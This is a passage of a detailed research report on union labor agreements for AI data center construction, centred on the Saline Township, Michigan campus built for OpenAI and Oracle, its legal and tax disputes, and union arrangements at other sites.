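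The 2021 study relied on cost estimates from before construction. *Evaluating the Impact of Project Labor Agreements* (Lopezlira, 2024), a May 2024 study for the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, applied Ward's method to newer data. Costs were still higher with a PLA, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of a limited number of buildings can easily miss a real difference, so this result does not show that PLAs have no effect on costs. Ward objected that the city's data were inaccurate. CalMatters (2024) reported that the Labor Center acknowledged problems with the data but thought it premature to withdraw the findings.

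In August 2024, Ward published new results based on the actual costs of completed projects. Those with a PLA cost 21% more and took 27% longer than similar projects without one, according to The Truth About PLAs' *Independent Study Confirms Project Labor Agreements Increase Costs and Delay Affordable Housing* (2024). California YIMBY's *Construction Costs Up* puts the differences at $92,700 per home and eight months. Ward's new results are the better evidence on cost because they don't depend on developers' forecasts. But the PLA applied only to larger buildings, so it is hard to separate the effect of the labor terms from that of building size.

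Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Lopezlira cites studies of school construction in Massachusetts with results similar to Ward's. A 2021 paper by Phillips and Waitzman found no significant effect of PLAs on the number of bidders after accounting for project size and other factors. Lopezlira describes it as the only peer-reviewed study of whether PLAs discourage contractors from bidding.

The evidence on safety is much thinner. *Celebrating a Half-Century of Excellence* (2021), from *The Construction User*, a magazine that union contractors publish, credits NMA projects with more than 310 million injury-free hours over 20 years. That total comes from an award for projects with no injuries, so it excludes projects that had any and doesn't give an injury rate. There is also no comparison with similar sites that had no PLA.

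### Do the results apply to data centers?

The 21% cost increase for housing almost certainly doesn't apply to data centers. It is a share of a project's total cost, and labor makes up much less of that total for a data center than for housing. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a 21% increase would be $10.5 billion, 13 times the estimated bill for on-site labor.

The finding on delay would worry OpenAI's partners more. At an interest rate of 5%, $50 billion costs $2.5 billion a year to finance, so an eight-month delay would cost about $1.7 billion, or twice the labor bill. The real financing cost would be lower, because companies don't buy all the chips at the start, but they would also lose revenue while they waited. On the same assumptions, each day that a strike delayed the opening would cost nearly $7 million. A contract that reliably prevented strikes could therefore be worth higher wages.

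Whether a PLA causes delay probably depends on which contractors are available. Nonunion firms do much of the country's apartment construction, so the Los Angeles PLA may have left developers with fewer companies to choose from. In southeast Michigan, many of the electrical and mechanical contractors big enough for a data center already work with the unions, so a PLA excludes fewer firms. A PLA in much of Texas would exclude many more, so the Los Angeles results may be a better guide there.

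### The open-shop objection

Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association for open-shop contractors, has opposed PLAs for decades. One of its chapters challenged the PLA for the Boston Harbor cleanup, but in 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that a public owner could require a PLA, as a private owner can. ABC objects most strongly when governments impose them, because taxpayers bear any extra cost. That argument is weaker for data centers, where private companies choose the agreement and pay for it, although many data centers receive tax breaks.

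ABC also argues that PLAs are unfair to open-shop firms and their employees, an argument that applies equally to private projects. Roughly nine in ten American construction workers don't belong to a union. To work on an NMA site, an open-shop electrical company would have to sign with the IBEW, hire through its hall instead of bringing its own crew, and pay into its benefit funds. If the company already had a retirement plan for its employees, it would have to pay for both or cut its own. Employees who did get onto the site might leave before they qualified for a union pension, which often takes five years.

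The unions reply that any company can sign and that nonmembers can use the hiring hall. They say a common wage stops contractors from winning bids by paying less and protects the contributions that fund apprenticeships. Union members in California cited Lopezlira's results to argue that PLAs don't make projects more expensive.

As the unions say, the rules don't formally exclude anyone. But the national union can refuse a contractor's request for a site, and an open-shop firm that can't rely on its own crew loses much of what it has to offer. The objection is serious for those firms, regardless of how a PLA affects the customer's costs.

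Open-shop contractors also point out that their workers rarely strike, so a PLA protects customers from a risk that the unions create. This is a good argument where a developer can staff a large site without the unions, but it would be hard to find 2,500 tradespeople that way around Ann Arbor. A developer there would face the risk of local strikes even without a PLA, so it has good reason to want a contract that rules them out.

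## What has happened at the first site, in Michigan?

The Saline Township campus, which the companies call The Barn, was already under construction when OpenAI and the unions announced their partnership. More than four months before that, the governor had promised 2,500 union construction jobs there. The labor agreement of April 2026 turned that promise into a contract, but union members would probably have built most of the campus without it.

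### The refusal, the lawsuit and the settlement

Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office approached OpenAI in February 2025, soon after Stargate launched, according to *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026). That spring, Whitmer and Altman met by video with the developer Related Digital and the utility DTE. Related Digital was comparing four Michigan sites with help from DTE and Walbridge, now the general contractor. By May it had a deal to buy the Saline Township land from three owners, months before its proposal reached the township government.

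The township has fewer than 3,000 residents and a budget of about $1 million a year. Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland. The planning commission said no, and on 10 September 2025 the township board voted four to one against it. Kelly Marion, the township clerk, cast the vote in favor. She told Goldman that she wasn't keen on a data center but did not think the township could beat Related Digital in court.

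Two days later, Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", meaning that the township had unreasonably shut out a legitimate use of land. The township had no land zoned for industry, which made the claim hard to fight. Its insurer would pay for a defense only up to a limit, and Marion feared that homeowners would owe tens of thousands of dollars if the township lost. The lawyers also warned that the developer could get around local zoning by working with the University of Michigan. The board voted 4–1 to settle, and a county judge approved the settlement in October.

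The settlement is a consent judgment, which has the force of a court order. It let the project go ahead, with limits on noise, water use and expansion. The developer also agreed to pay about $14 million: $8 million for fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. That is 14 times the township's annual budget but less than 0.1% of the construction cost.

The land is still zoned for agriculture. In January 2026 the board voted to keep it that way, and the developers said they would build under the consent judgment anyway, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Data center plan moving forward despite zoning change in Saline Township* (2026). Rezoning could have triggered a referendum, so the board's decision left residents without a zoning change to vote on.

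Kathryn Haushalter, a former Marine whose farmhouse faces the site, tried to join the lawsuit as a defendant to challenge the settlement. A judge denied her request in February, partly because she had applied late and the deal was already under way. Her husband works in the trades, so the dispute is not simply between residents and construction workers.

### The October announcement and the start of work

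On 30 October 2025, Whitmer, OpenAI, Related Digital and DTE announced the project. Whitmer expected it to create 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 more in the surrounding community, Davidson reported for the news site Michigan Advance. The companies have since repeated those numbers with small variations.

Accounts of when work began differ by several months. One resident told Goldman that Related Digital had been "moving dirt" since November. Oracle's application for a tax break lists 6 February 2026 as the start of improvements to the property, and Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news organization, put the start of work in the spring. These dates probably mark different stages of the job, since crews have to clear and level a site before pouring foundations. On 24 April, four days after the labor agreement, Related Digital and its financial partner Blackstone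 said that major construction was "well underway".

### Who negotiated the labor agreement

Walbridge seems to have done much of the work of negotiating the agreement. NABTU called the company "instrumental" in the negotiations when it announced the agreement on 20 April. Bruce Beal, the president of Related Digital's parent company, said that Walbridge's relationships with the Michigan trades "led the way", according to DBusiness' *Related Digital's $16B Saline Township Data Center is Walbridge's Largest Project Ever*. Beal said the agreement was with both NABTU and the Michigan building trades. It covers all 14 of NABTU's unions.

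OpenAI has claimed only a supporting role. In a Bridge Michigan opinion column, *Building AI infrastructure the Michigan way*, the company wrote that it "worked with our partners at Related Digital and Walbridge" on the agreement, but it did not explain what it did. OpenAI may have pressed the developer for a union contract, or it may have mostly lent its name to one that Walbridge was going to sign anyway. The April announcement came less than six weeks after the BlackRock summit. That is quick for a deal covering 14 unions, even one based on a standard text, so Walbridge and the unions had probably started talking before the summit.

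In June, Oracle called the project labor agreement at The Barn "first-in-the-nation" and said that the campus was the first data center to have one based on the National Maintenance Agreement. This is a narrow claim. Other data centers may have had project labor agreements of a different type, or contractors may have used the National Maintenance Agreement on a data center without adding a project labor agreement. DBusiness shortened the claim to "a first-in-the-nation project labor agreement" in its opening description of the project, which makes it sound much broader.

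In April, NABTU claimed only that The Barn was the first data center under its memorandum with OpenAI, though it would have had every reason to advertise a national first. The narrower claim is true but not very informative, because some site had to be first under the memorandum.

### What the partnership changed

Beal said in April that Michigan's union workforce was "a huge factor in the selection of this site". The company was choosing its site in the spring of 2025, almost a year before the partnership. A developer that picks southeast Michigan for its union labor and hires Walbridge would probably have used union workers without the partnership.

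The hours worked also suggest that union members were on the site before the agreement. Oracle counted more than 300,000 union hours by 1 June, six weeks after the agreement. The 700 or so people on the site could have worked about 170,000 hours in those six weeks at 40 hours a week, or 250,000 at 60. Unless the workforce was much larger in May than on 1 June, some of the union hours must date from before 20 April.

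The agreement let the unions enforce the governor's promise and brought all 14 trades under one set of rules, including a ban on strikes. Some of the smaller jobs, such as painting or roofing, might otherwise have gone to open-shop firms, though nobody has published a list of bids that would show this. The National Maintenance Agreement has been available to contractors for decades, and Walbridge could have proposed it without OpenAI's help.

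On 24 April, four days after the unions and companies announced the labor deal, Related Digital announced that it had secured the project's financing. The deal may have mattered to the lenders, because they worry about delay and the unions promised not to strike. But the companies haven't connected the two events, and the financing must have taken months to arrange.

The most concrete addition for apprentices is a "Safety and Quality Center" that Walbridge is setting up on the campus to support electrical training. The electrical program in Ann Arbor turns away applicants partly for lack of space, so even a few modular classrooms could help. DBusiness does not give the center's capacity or present the center as a result of OpenAI's partnership. Neither Walbridge nor the unions appear to have said how many workers at The Barn are apprentices. That number would be a better measure of what the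 project does for training.

### The workforce so far

Walbridge had counted more than 200,000 hours in May, and Oracle's figure on 1 June was over 300,000. The two counts are consistent. At 40 hours a week, 700 people work 28,000 hours, so they would need three and a half weeks to add another 100,000. The companies do not appear to have released a newer count, and the 2,500 jobs remain a forecast. (Oracle's own page about the site has a range of 2,500–3,000.)

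The forecast comes to 5,000 person-years over two years, which is hard to reconcile with progress on the site. By June, the workers had supplied 150 person-years, or 3% of the forecast, yet Oracle described the first of the three data halls as "nearing completion" and said all the other buildings were under construction.

Oracle may have meant only the shell of the hall, with most of the electrical and pipe work still to come, but the remaining work would have to be enormous to reach 5,000 person-years. The 2,500 figure seems more likely to be the peak workforce, or the total number of people who will work at The Barn at some point during construction. Either way, the average would be well below 2,500.

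Whitmer said Michiganders would be "first in line" for these jobs. The hiring halls make that likely as long as they have local members to send. Giving local workers priority will be harder if the workforce does more than triple, because the IBEW local for the area has a little over 800 members, and many already work for other customers.

### How much it costs and when it opens

Published cost figures for The Barn range from $4.8 billion to $56 billion, partly because the project grew and partly because only some figures include the computers.

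| Figure | When it was current | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | Fall 2025 | The project as the settlement and first tax plans described it |
| $7 billion | October 2025 | The investment the companies announced |
| $16 billion | April 2026 onward | Construction and development, without computers |
| $43 billion | July 2026 | The value in Oracle's request for a tax break |
| $56 billion | June 2026 | $16 billion plus $40 billion for Oracle's equipment |

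The $43 billion and $56 billion figures are only weeks apart, so growth can't explain the gap. An Oracle company filed the tax application, while Related Digital owns the buildings, so the $43 billion may be mostly Oracle's $40 billion of equipment and include little of the construction cost. The $16 billion figure is the most relevant to construction workers, though on-site labor would probably be only about $800 million of it.

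Reports differ on when the site will open. Bridge Michigan reported in June that construction would finish at the end of 2027 and operations would start in early 2028. A few weeks earlier, DBusiness had put the opening in 2029. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that Oracle had already moved some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, but it did not identify The Barn as one of them. Both opening dates could be right if the first of the three halls opens in 2028 and the last in 2029. The companies have said only that the first buildings are on schedule.

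### The July votes on the tax break

The settlement required the township to approve a 50% property tax break for 12 years. When Oracle's request came before the board on 8 July 2026, so many residents came to object that the trustees put off the vote.

The trustees met again on 14 July and, after nearly two more hours of objections, unanimously approved the tax break, but only on the first $4.8 billion of the project's value. They argued that this was the size of the project when they settled. According to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026), the break had been worth $147 million a year on the full $43 billion and would now be worth less than $20 million. Related Digital's spokesperson called the vote inconsistent with the consent judgment.

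The cap lasted three days. The township's attorney warned that it violated the judgment and could lead to damages and legal costs, and on 17 July the board voted 5 to 0 to remove it (Planet Detroit, 2026). In proportion to the project's value, the cap would have been worth about $130 million a year to schools, the county and other local bodies, or almost $1.6 billion over the 12 years.

The township kept one protection, which lets it collect the taxes it gave up if the companies don't finish the project or don't run it for the full 12 years. As Bridge Michigan describes it, the clause depends on whether the data center operates, not on how many people work there.

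Even with the tax break, The Barn would pay an average of $147 million a year in taxes, a very large sum for a rural area. Township documents that Bridge Michigan obtained allot $105 million of that to state and local education and $27 million to Washtenaw County, which leaves about $15 million for the township and all other recipients.

In June, however, Oracle had said that Saline Township alone would receive "almost half of the benefit", or about $500,000 per resident over the lease. The documents don't support this unless Oracle was counting school money as the township's. Oracle's earlier estimate fits them much better. In the fall, Oracle (2025) had promised the township at least $1.6 million a year, and scaling that up from a $4.8 billion project to a $43 billion one gives $14 million a year. OpenAI's total was also far lower than Oracle's. On the same day in June that Oracle predicted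 over $150 million a year for nearly two decades, OpenAI put the total at $1 billion over the lease term.

The state separately exempts data centers from its 6% sales and use taxes if they invest at least $250 million and meet other conditions. If all $40 billion of Oracle's equipment qualified, the exemption would be worth $2.4 billion, more than the $1.8 billion from the township's tax break. State representative Dylan Wegela, a Democrat who wants to repeal the exemption, called it "a complete betrayal of the working class". The building trades would presumably disagree that it betrays their own members.

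Haushalter and Ellis Boal, an attorney, have since tried to stop the local tax break. In August they asked the State Tax Commission to reject it, arguing that the township never held a public hearing before creating the special district the break depends on. The township had scheduled a hearing for 10 September 2025. Its attorney told the board to skip it after the trustees refused the rezoning, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026). The board still created the district in October, under the settlement.

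Boal also argues that the township can't fix the mistake now. A company has to apply within six months of starting construction, and by Oracle's own start date that period ended on 6 August, six days before he and Haushalter sent their letter. The outcome of their objection is unclear. If they win, the township could be under a court order to grant a tax break that the state won't allow.

### Temporary and permanent jobs

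If the forecasts are right, The Barn will employ more than five times as many people during construction as afterward. The 450 permanent employees would need 11 years, almost exactly the length of the tax break, to do as much work as 2,500 construction workers do in two. If the construction workforce averages half of 2,500, the permanent employees would need under six years to match its work.

The permanent jobs are a nontrivial part of the total, but they go to different people than the construction jobs. An electrician who helps build The Barn will need another job by 2028 or 2029. The companies describe the construction jobs as union jobs and the permanent ones only as "well-paying", and they haven't promised that Oracle's technicians will have a union. The trades might get some later work on the site, since Oracle will have to maintain the cooling and power systems and replace old computers.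 The National Maintenance Agreement was made for that kind of work, but the parties haven't said whether their own agreement lasts beyond construction.

The 450 permanent jobs are very few for the amount invested, which is about $124 million per job. If the state and local tax breaks are worth $4.2 billion in total, they come to around $9 million per job. Supporters would answer that the main public benefit is tax revenue, which is a fair point because the land produced almost none as farmland.

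The companies also expect 1,500 jobs across the county, and OpenAI expects another 1,000 "indirect" jobs. Neither estimate has a published method. Estimates like these usually count people such as restaurant staff and suppliers, some of whom would have had work anyway.

### The residents' objections and the companies' promises

Many residents don't want an industrial site in a farming township, and no commitment on power or water can answer that objection. One neighbor, Josh Fraley, told The Sun Times News that he came to accept The Barn because he concluded that the land "wasn't going to stay farmland" whatever happened (*'The Barn' Opens Its Doors as AI Giants Make Their Case*, 2026). The sellers had said they might otherwise sell to a solar company or a housing developer.

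The companies say they will preserve more than 750 acres of farmland, wetlands and open space. Related Digital's land in Saline Township covers 575 acres, and the campus takes up 250 of them, so much of the preserved land must be outside the township. The developer also bought 475 acres in neighboring Bridgewater Township and expects to leave them undeveloped.

Electricity is the issue with the most money at stake for people far from the site. The Barn will use 1.4 GW, about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity. OpenAI has promised that the project will pay for its own energy and infrastructure and will not raise local customers' bills. DTE plans to supply the power from existing plants, with new batteries that the project will pay for.

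State regulators conditionally approved DTE's contracts in December 2025. They used a fast procedure that skips the usual detailed review for projects that won't raise other customers' rates, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions* (2025). Critics had wanted them to review whether rates would rise. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, appealed. She argues that DTE blacked out so much of the contracts that the public versions do not prove the companies' claims, and her appeal was still pending in April, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

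Oracle estimates that the batteries will save other customers $300 million, apparently in total, but DBusiness reports the savings as $300 million a year. Outsiders can't check either figure without the full contracts.

Some of the residents' worries about electricity are weaker. One protester said that DTE clearly couldn't supply a data center because her power goes out 10 to 15 times a year. But frequent outages in rural areas usually happen because storms damage local lines, not because there are too few power plants. Haushalter's concern about outages is more specific. Data centers often run diesel generators when the grid fails, and her five children play across the road. The promises about bills and water don't cover the generators' exhaust.

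The companies have a better answer to concerns about water. Residents rely on private wells and feared that the cooling system would drain the groundwater. The Barn will use a closed loop, which circulates the same water instead of evaporating it. OpenAI says filling the loop takes roughly as much water as a few Olympic swimming pools, and that it then needs only small top-ups. The consent judgment also restricts water use, so the township doesn't have to rely on the companies' assurances.

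Haushalter worries that rain the fields used to absorb will run off roofs and pavement and flood the surrounding land, which a closed loop would not prevent. Related Digital says its drainage will control runoff better than the farmland did. That is possible, but residents won't know until the campus has been through a few heavy storms.

Construction has been the most immediate nuisance. A state traffic study had found that the project would have minimal effects, according to Davidson. By March 2026, residents of the nearby city of Saline were complaining about gravel trucks, noise and dust, and city officials had met with contractors about traffic enforcement, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. The $10 million for the city's recreation center came in June. It is separate from the $14 million in the settlement and, unlike that money, seems to have been voluntary.

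The dispute has been hard on the township's officials, who initially voted against the project. One resident started a campaign to recall three board members because he thought they had given in too easily. In May, the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in tears over threats against her, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. On 10 June, the township approved a one-year moratorium on industrial development while it rewrites its zoning rules, but work on The Barn continued.

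### The governor's race and a possible moratorium

Whitmer, the project's strongest supporter in Michigan politics, did not run for governor in 2026. Jocelyn Benson, the Democratic candidate, is married to Ryan Friedrichs, a vice president at Related Companies, the parent of The Barn's developer. Friedrichs said he would recuse himself from any projects before the state if she won, and Benson said her family did not profit from data centers.

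Benson became more cautious about data centers during the campaign. On her website, under *Data Centers*, she accepted them only if they brought "well-paying union jobs" and low energy costs. In June she went further and supported a statewide moratorium on new ones (Briscoe, 2026, *Benson supports statewide moratorium on new data centers*). By July she was talking about a much narrower idea, public hearings and possible moratoriums for companies that broke the rules. Her Republican opponent, John James, gave a campaign speech outside the site in October.

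Benson won. Blitchok (2026) reports in *Data center news* that by the end of November, advocacy groups expected her administration to impose a statewide moratorium. They may be too confident, because legislative leaders preferred regulation to a pause when Whitmer proposed new rules in July. Oracle supported Whitmer's plan, and one of its chief executives has since admitted that the technology industry handled local communities badly.

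A moratorium on new data centers would probably come too late to stop The Barn. Three bills from Republican representative Jennifer Wortz would block permits and prevent new data centers from operating until 1 April 2027, according to WLEN's *Data center moratorium introduced in Michigan*. The Barn won't be ready to operate by then anyway. The block on permits could be more of a problem, depending on how lawmakers define "new". Braddock (2026) reported in *Saline River at center of permit request tied to Oracle, OpenAI* that a request for a permit involving the Saline River was still open at the end of July.

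The building trades have more to lose from a long pause. Their members will finish The Barn in 2028 or 2029 and will then need other work. An apprentice who started in the fall of 2026 will still have two or three years of training left. If Michigan has stopped approving data centers by then, those apprentices will need contractors with other kinds of projects, or they will have to travel for work.

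## Do OpenAI's other sites and other technology companies use union labor?

The Michigan site appears to be the only one that OpenAI and the unions have placed under their memorandum. Unions also expect to do much of the work at the campuses in Wisconsin and southern Ohio, but the Wisconsin arrangement is older than the partnership, and the Ohio campus has its own memorandum. The unions' role at the Texas sites is unclear. In Georgia, where OpenAI has the most control over construction, it has promised to give local contractors priority but has not mentioned unions.

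### OpenAI's sites outside Michigan

OpenAI had seven US sites under development in April 2026 and added two very large ones that summer. The table covers all of them except Saline Township.

| Site | Who builds it | Union arrangement | Before or after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, with three general contractors | Pledge to use local union labor as far as possible | Before |
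| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Backing from the state trades council; formal agreement unclear | Unclear |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, with Bechtel and Kiewit | Its own memorandum with NABTU | Reported after |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI, with a partner it had not chosen by July | None in OpenAI's announcement | – |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Unclear | – |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Unclear | – |
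| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Unclear | – |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Unclear | – |

In Wisconsin, Vantage Data Centers (2025) and the Wisconsin Building Trades Council, which represents 40,000 workers, pledged that the campus would rely on local union labor "to the fullest extent possible". They made the pledge on 30 October 2025, the day Michigan's governor announced the Saline Township project, and expected a peak of more than 4,000 construction workers over three years. At the groundbreaking, the council's executive director, Emily Pritzkow, described the campus as "all built with union hands". MMAC's *Elevating a community*, an article from Milwaukee's chamber of commerce, quotes her but also calls union labor a "priority", which is weaker because a general contractor can give union firms priority and still hire open-shop firms.

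In May 2026, OSHA (2026), the federal workplace safety agency, drew up a safety partnership agreement for the site with labor unions and three general contractors: Weitz, Whiting-Turner, and a joint venture called Turner McCarthy. The agreement doesn't determine who gets hired, but OSHA would have little reason to include unions if they had few members on the site.

The New Mexico campus, called Project Jupiter, has the support of the state's building trades council. In an announcement by STACK Infrastructure, the council's director, Brian Condit, spoke of "coordinating on New Mexico's union labor" and of more than 2,500 construction jobs. That suggests some understanding with the developer, but it's unclear whether or when the two sides signed anything.

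The site has already passed Condit's number. In *Project Jupiter*, an Oracle blog post, Pitcock (2026) counted more than 2,700 construction workers at the end of July, over 600 of whom had joined that month. Nearly 700 were New Mexico residents, so about three quarters came from other states, though many of those may live close by, since the county borders El Paso, Texas. The workers had put in more than 2 million hours. Oracle had reported its 300,000 hours in Michigan as union hours but gave only a total for New Mexico, which is weak evidence that the workforce there includes both union and nonunion workers.

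Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter site work continues despite high court’s pause on permits* quotes an Oracle spokesperson as saying that the project takes a "Doña Ana County-first hiring approach". Hiring locally does not require using union labor, since an open-shop contractor can hire entirely within the county. Union halls can also staff a site with workers from other states.

In Pike County, Ohio, SB Energy has chosen the engineering company Bechtel to build the data center and Kiewit to build the power plants, according to the Boilermakers' *Portsmouth Consortium Data Center to employ skilled trades*. OpenAI said the campus's own memorandum with NABTU was "to commit to the project being built", which could mean a commitment to build with union labor or only that the unions support the project. OpenAI also plans to work with the Ohio trades council to prepare residents for jobs,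 but its announcement doesn't mention a project labor agreement.

The Boilermakers write as if the use of union labor were already settled. Joe Ledford, an official of the Chillicothe local, expects its membership to at least double within two to three years, but he expects little of that growth to come from the data center itself ("we won't get much with that"). Boilermakers will mostly work on the gas plants. Electricians and pipefitters should get a lot of work from both the plants and the data center, so even if union workers build the whole campus, some crafts will benefit much more than others.

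According to the same article, the first phase will employ about 10,000 construction workers, and the eventual 35,000 jobs will be spread over "multiple decades" of building and maintenance. OpenAI, by contrast, expects 35,000 construction jobs in six years. If the union's timetable is right, the local shortage of workers will be milder than OpenAI's number implies.

OpenAI's Georgia site is the most informative about its own preferences. ConstructConnect's *OpenAI Plans $20 Billion Georgia Data Center with 3.2 GW of Power* (2026) reported that OpenAI is the lead designer and developer for the first time at the site, in Effingham County near Savannah. (Other reports put the cost at $30 billion.) OpenAI is in charge there, so it doesn't have to persuade Oracle or a landlord to hire union contractors. It has also hired Brent Mayo, who helped build xAI's data center in Memphis, to run construction.

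OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) doesn't mention unions, NABTU or registered apprenticeships, although OpenAI had said four months earlier that it would work with NABTU to help AI construction support union careers. In it, OpenAI promises thousands of jobs, priority for local contractors, $80 million in community benefits and an annual public audit. OpenAI named the unions prominently when it announced its Ohio campus, less than four weeks after the Georgia announcement.

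The difference probably reflects the location. Unions are weak in most Southern states, and praising them may not win over a county government in rural Georgia. The project is also at an early stage. In July, OpenAI was still looking for a partner to build and operate the site, and that partner could sign a union agreement later. OpenAI might be able to sign one itself, since a developer that directs the work is more like a construction employer than a tenant is.

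Much less is known about labor at the Texas sites. A crew of 6,400 was working in Abilene in September 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025), but it is unclear how many were union members. Two of the Texas developers have made union arrangements elsewhere, Vantage in Wisconsin and SB Energy in Ohio, but those arrangements are for particular campuses. Open-shop firms do most construction in Texas, so the sites most likely use a mix of union and open-shop labor, with union crews doing some of the electrical and pipe work. At Lordstown, Epoch AI could see cleared land but no large-scale data center construction in February 2026.

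In April, NABTU called the Michigan site the first data center built under the March memorandum, and no second one appears to have been announced. OpenAI's nine sites have about 23 GW of planned capacity, counting the Ohio campus at its full 10 GW, and the Michigan site accounts for 6% of that. If Wisconsin and the Ohio campus in Pike County are included, a little over half of the planned capacity has some published commitment to union labor. Most of that is the Ohio campus, and the terms of its memorandum are not public.

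### How much data center construction is union?

Industry-wide estimates of union involvement in data center construction range from a third to over 90%, mostly because they count different things. Levy (2026) collected the main ones in the Associated Press story *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*. A spokesperson for the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association of construction companies, said data center labor probably resembles commercial construction, which is "roughly one-third union". Mark McManus, president of the UA, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said its members work on over 90% of US data center projects. Google said most of the labor on its own data centers is unionized.

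A project can have union members on it and still be built mostly by non-union workers. Suppose there are ten data centers with 1,000 workers each. On nine of them, a union contractor installs the cooling pipes with 100 members of the UA, and open-shop companies with no union members do all the other work at the ten sites. The UA would have members on 90% of the projects, but only 9% of the workers would be union members. McManus called his figure a "market share", but the UA's market share would be its share of the pipe work, which could be far lower than his figure.

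The UA is also unusually likely to have members on data center sites, because the contractors that can install the cooling pipes often have union agreements. A union of roofers or painters would probably have members on many fewer sites. The UA's number comes from an internal survey, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts a site where three members worked for a month.

AGC's estimate is closer to what most people mean by the question, but it is rough because it was inferred from a survey in late 2025, not from a count of workers on data center sites. It is also much higher than the union share of all construction workers, which is roughly one in ten. Part of that gap exists because the lower figure includes homebuilding, where unions have little presence. AGC may also have been describing companies, not workers. If a third of the companies are union and those companies are larger than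 average, more than a third of the workers could be union.

One third seems a reasonable guess for the national union share, though it varies widely. Google's claim of a majority fits this estimate, because a company that builds mostly in strongly unionized areas could be well above the average. Campuses of a gigawatt or more may also be above average, since few open-shop firms can supply hundreds of electricians at once.

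### Regional differences and union growth

Dorsey Hager, a leader of the Columbus building trades council, estimates in Levy that data centers account for at least 40% of its members' hours. The share is at least 50% for IBEW Local 26, which covers the Washington, D.C., area. These percentages show how much the unions depend on data centers, but they don't measure the unions' share of data center work. Local 26 could get half its hours from data centers even if open-shop companies built most of the ones in its territory.

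They do show that unions can get a lot of this work in a right-to-work state, because much of the data center construction around Washington is in Virginia. Arizona is also a right-to-work state. In December 2025, the Pima County Board of Supervisors approved a binding agreement that put Project Blue, a data center development in Tucson, under a project labor agreement. *Local 359 helps secure landmark project labor agreement*, from the sheet metal workers' union SMART, calls this rare for Arizona and says the project should be the first in Tucson built entirely by union members.

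The Tucson agreement came three months before OpenAI's partnership and four months before the Michigan labor agreement, so Michigan's can't have been the nation's first project labor agreement for a data center. Oracle's narrower claim may still be right. Developers also sign memorandums without help from an AI company. In Montana, Quantica Infrastructure signed one with a regional trades council to guide union construction of a data center and energy campus, according to Data Center Post's *Union Partnership Powers the Big Sky Campus*.

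Union membership is growing, but the growth is hard to measure. NABTU reported record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025. McGarvey compared the expansion to that of the 1950s and attributed it to data centers, power plants, and Biden-era subsidies for factories and the grid. The best evidence comes from individual locals. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants in its area closed. By May 2026 it was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices and needed more. Data centers contributed to that growth only indirectly, through their demand for electricity.

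NABTU's descriptions of itself are unreliable. In April 2026, it said that its unions and their contractors invested "almost $2 billion" a year in training. In August, its joint statement with Meta put the figure at more than $3 billion, and elsewhere NABTU has said $2.5 billion. Spending can't have grown by half in four months, so at least one of these numbers must be out of date or based on a different definition.

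McGarvey's forecast for apprentices should also be discounted somewhat. In Fox Business' *Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America’s AI infrastructure boom*, he said the unions have about 300,000 apprentices and "can ramp that up to a million, based on demand". Estimates by ABC, the open-shop contractors' association, imply about 224,000 union apprentices in the United States in fiscal 2025. The two figures may not conflict, because NABTU also covers Canada and ABC's data were incomplete. But a million apprentices would require more than three times as many instructors, classrooms and contractors' jobs, which are already scarce around Ann Arbor.

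### What other companies offer the trades

Microsoft was the next large technology company to announce a deal with NABTU, at the unions' April 2026 conference. Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* reported that the deal offers millions of craft workers free AI literacy courses with credentials. The deal also includes TradesFutures, the nonprofit that OpenAI supports. The announcement included no sum of money and no promise to build with union labor.

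The courses could help a foreman who wants to use AI to read drawings or plan a week's work, but they won't produce more electricians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the shortage of electrical workers the "single biggest challenge" for data center expansion in the United States, according to *BlackRock is splashing $100 million on training plumbers, electricians, and HVAC technicians* (Fore, 2026). Microsoft has asked some workers to commute as far as 75 miles.

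Meta has put far more money into construction training, but it started by working with the unions' competitors. According to Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026), the company committed $115 million to the academy's first year, with pilots in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. The training is free, and Meta guarantees every graduate a job. The real estate company CBRE manages the program, and ABC provides the training through its existing schools. Graduates receive a credential from NCCER, which ENR describes as serving open-shop construction in particular.

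Meta's course lasts five weeks (Munis, 2026, *A 5-week course and a guaranteed job*). At 40 hours a week, that is 200 hours, compared with 8,000 hours of on-the-job training for a union electrician. It is much closer in length to NABTU's preparatory courses, which take at least 120 hours and don't come with a guaranteed job. An academy graduate can pull cable or assist a crew, but someone qualified still has to supervise. Meta should have no trouble finding students, because its earlier program for fiber installers received 35,000 applications in a week. An unemployed 19-year-old may well prefer a job after five weeks to a place on a union's waiting list.

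Although ABC has long fought the building trades, Meta (2026) and NABTU announced a partnership in August 2026, two months after the academy's launch. The academy is to work with the unions' registered apprenticeship programs, which would give its students a route to full qualification. The statement gives no amount for NABTU, only "plans to grow their investment" over time, and it doesn't say that union members will build Meta's data centers.

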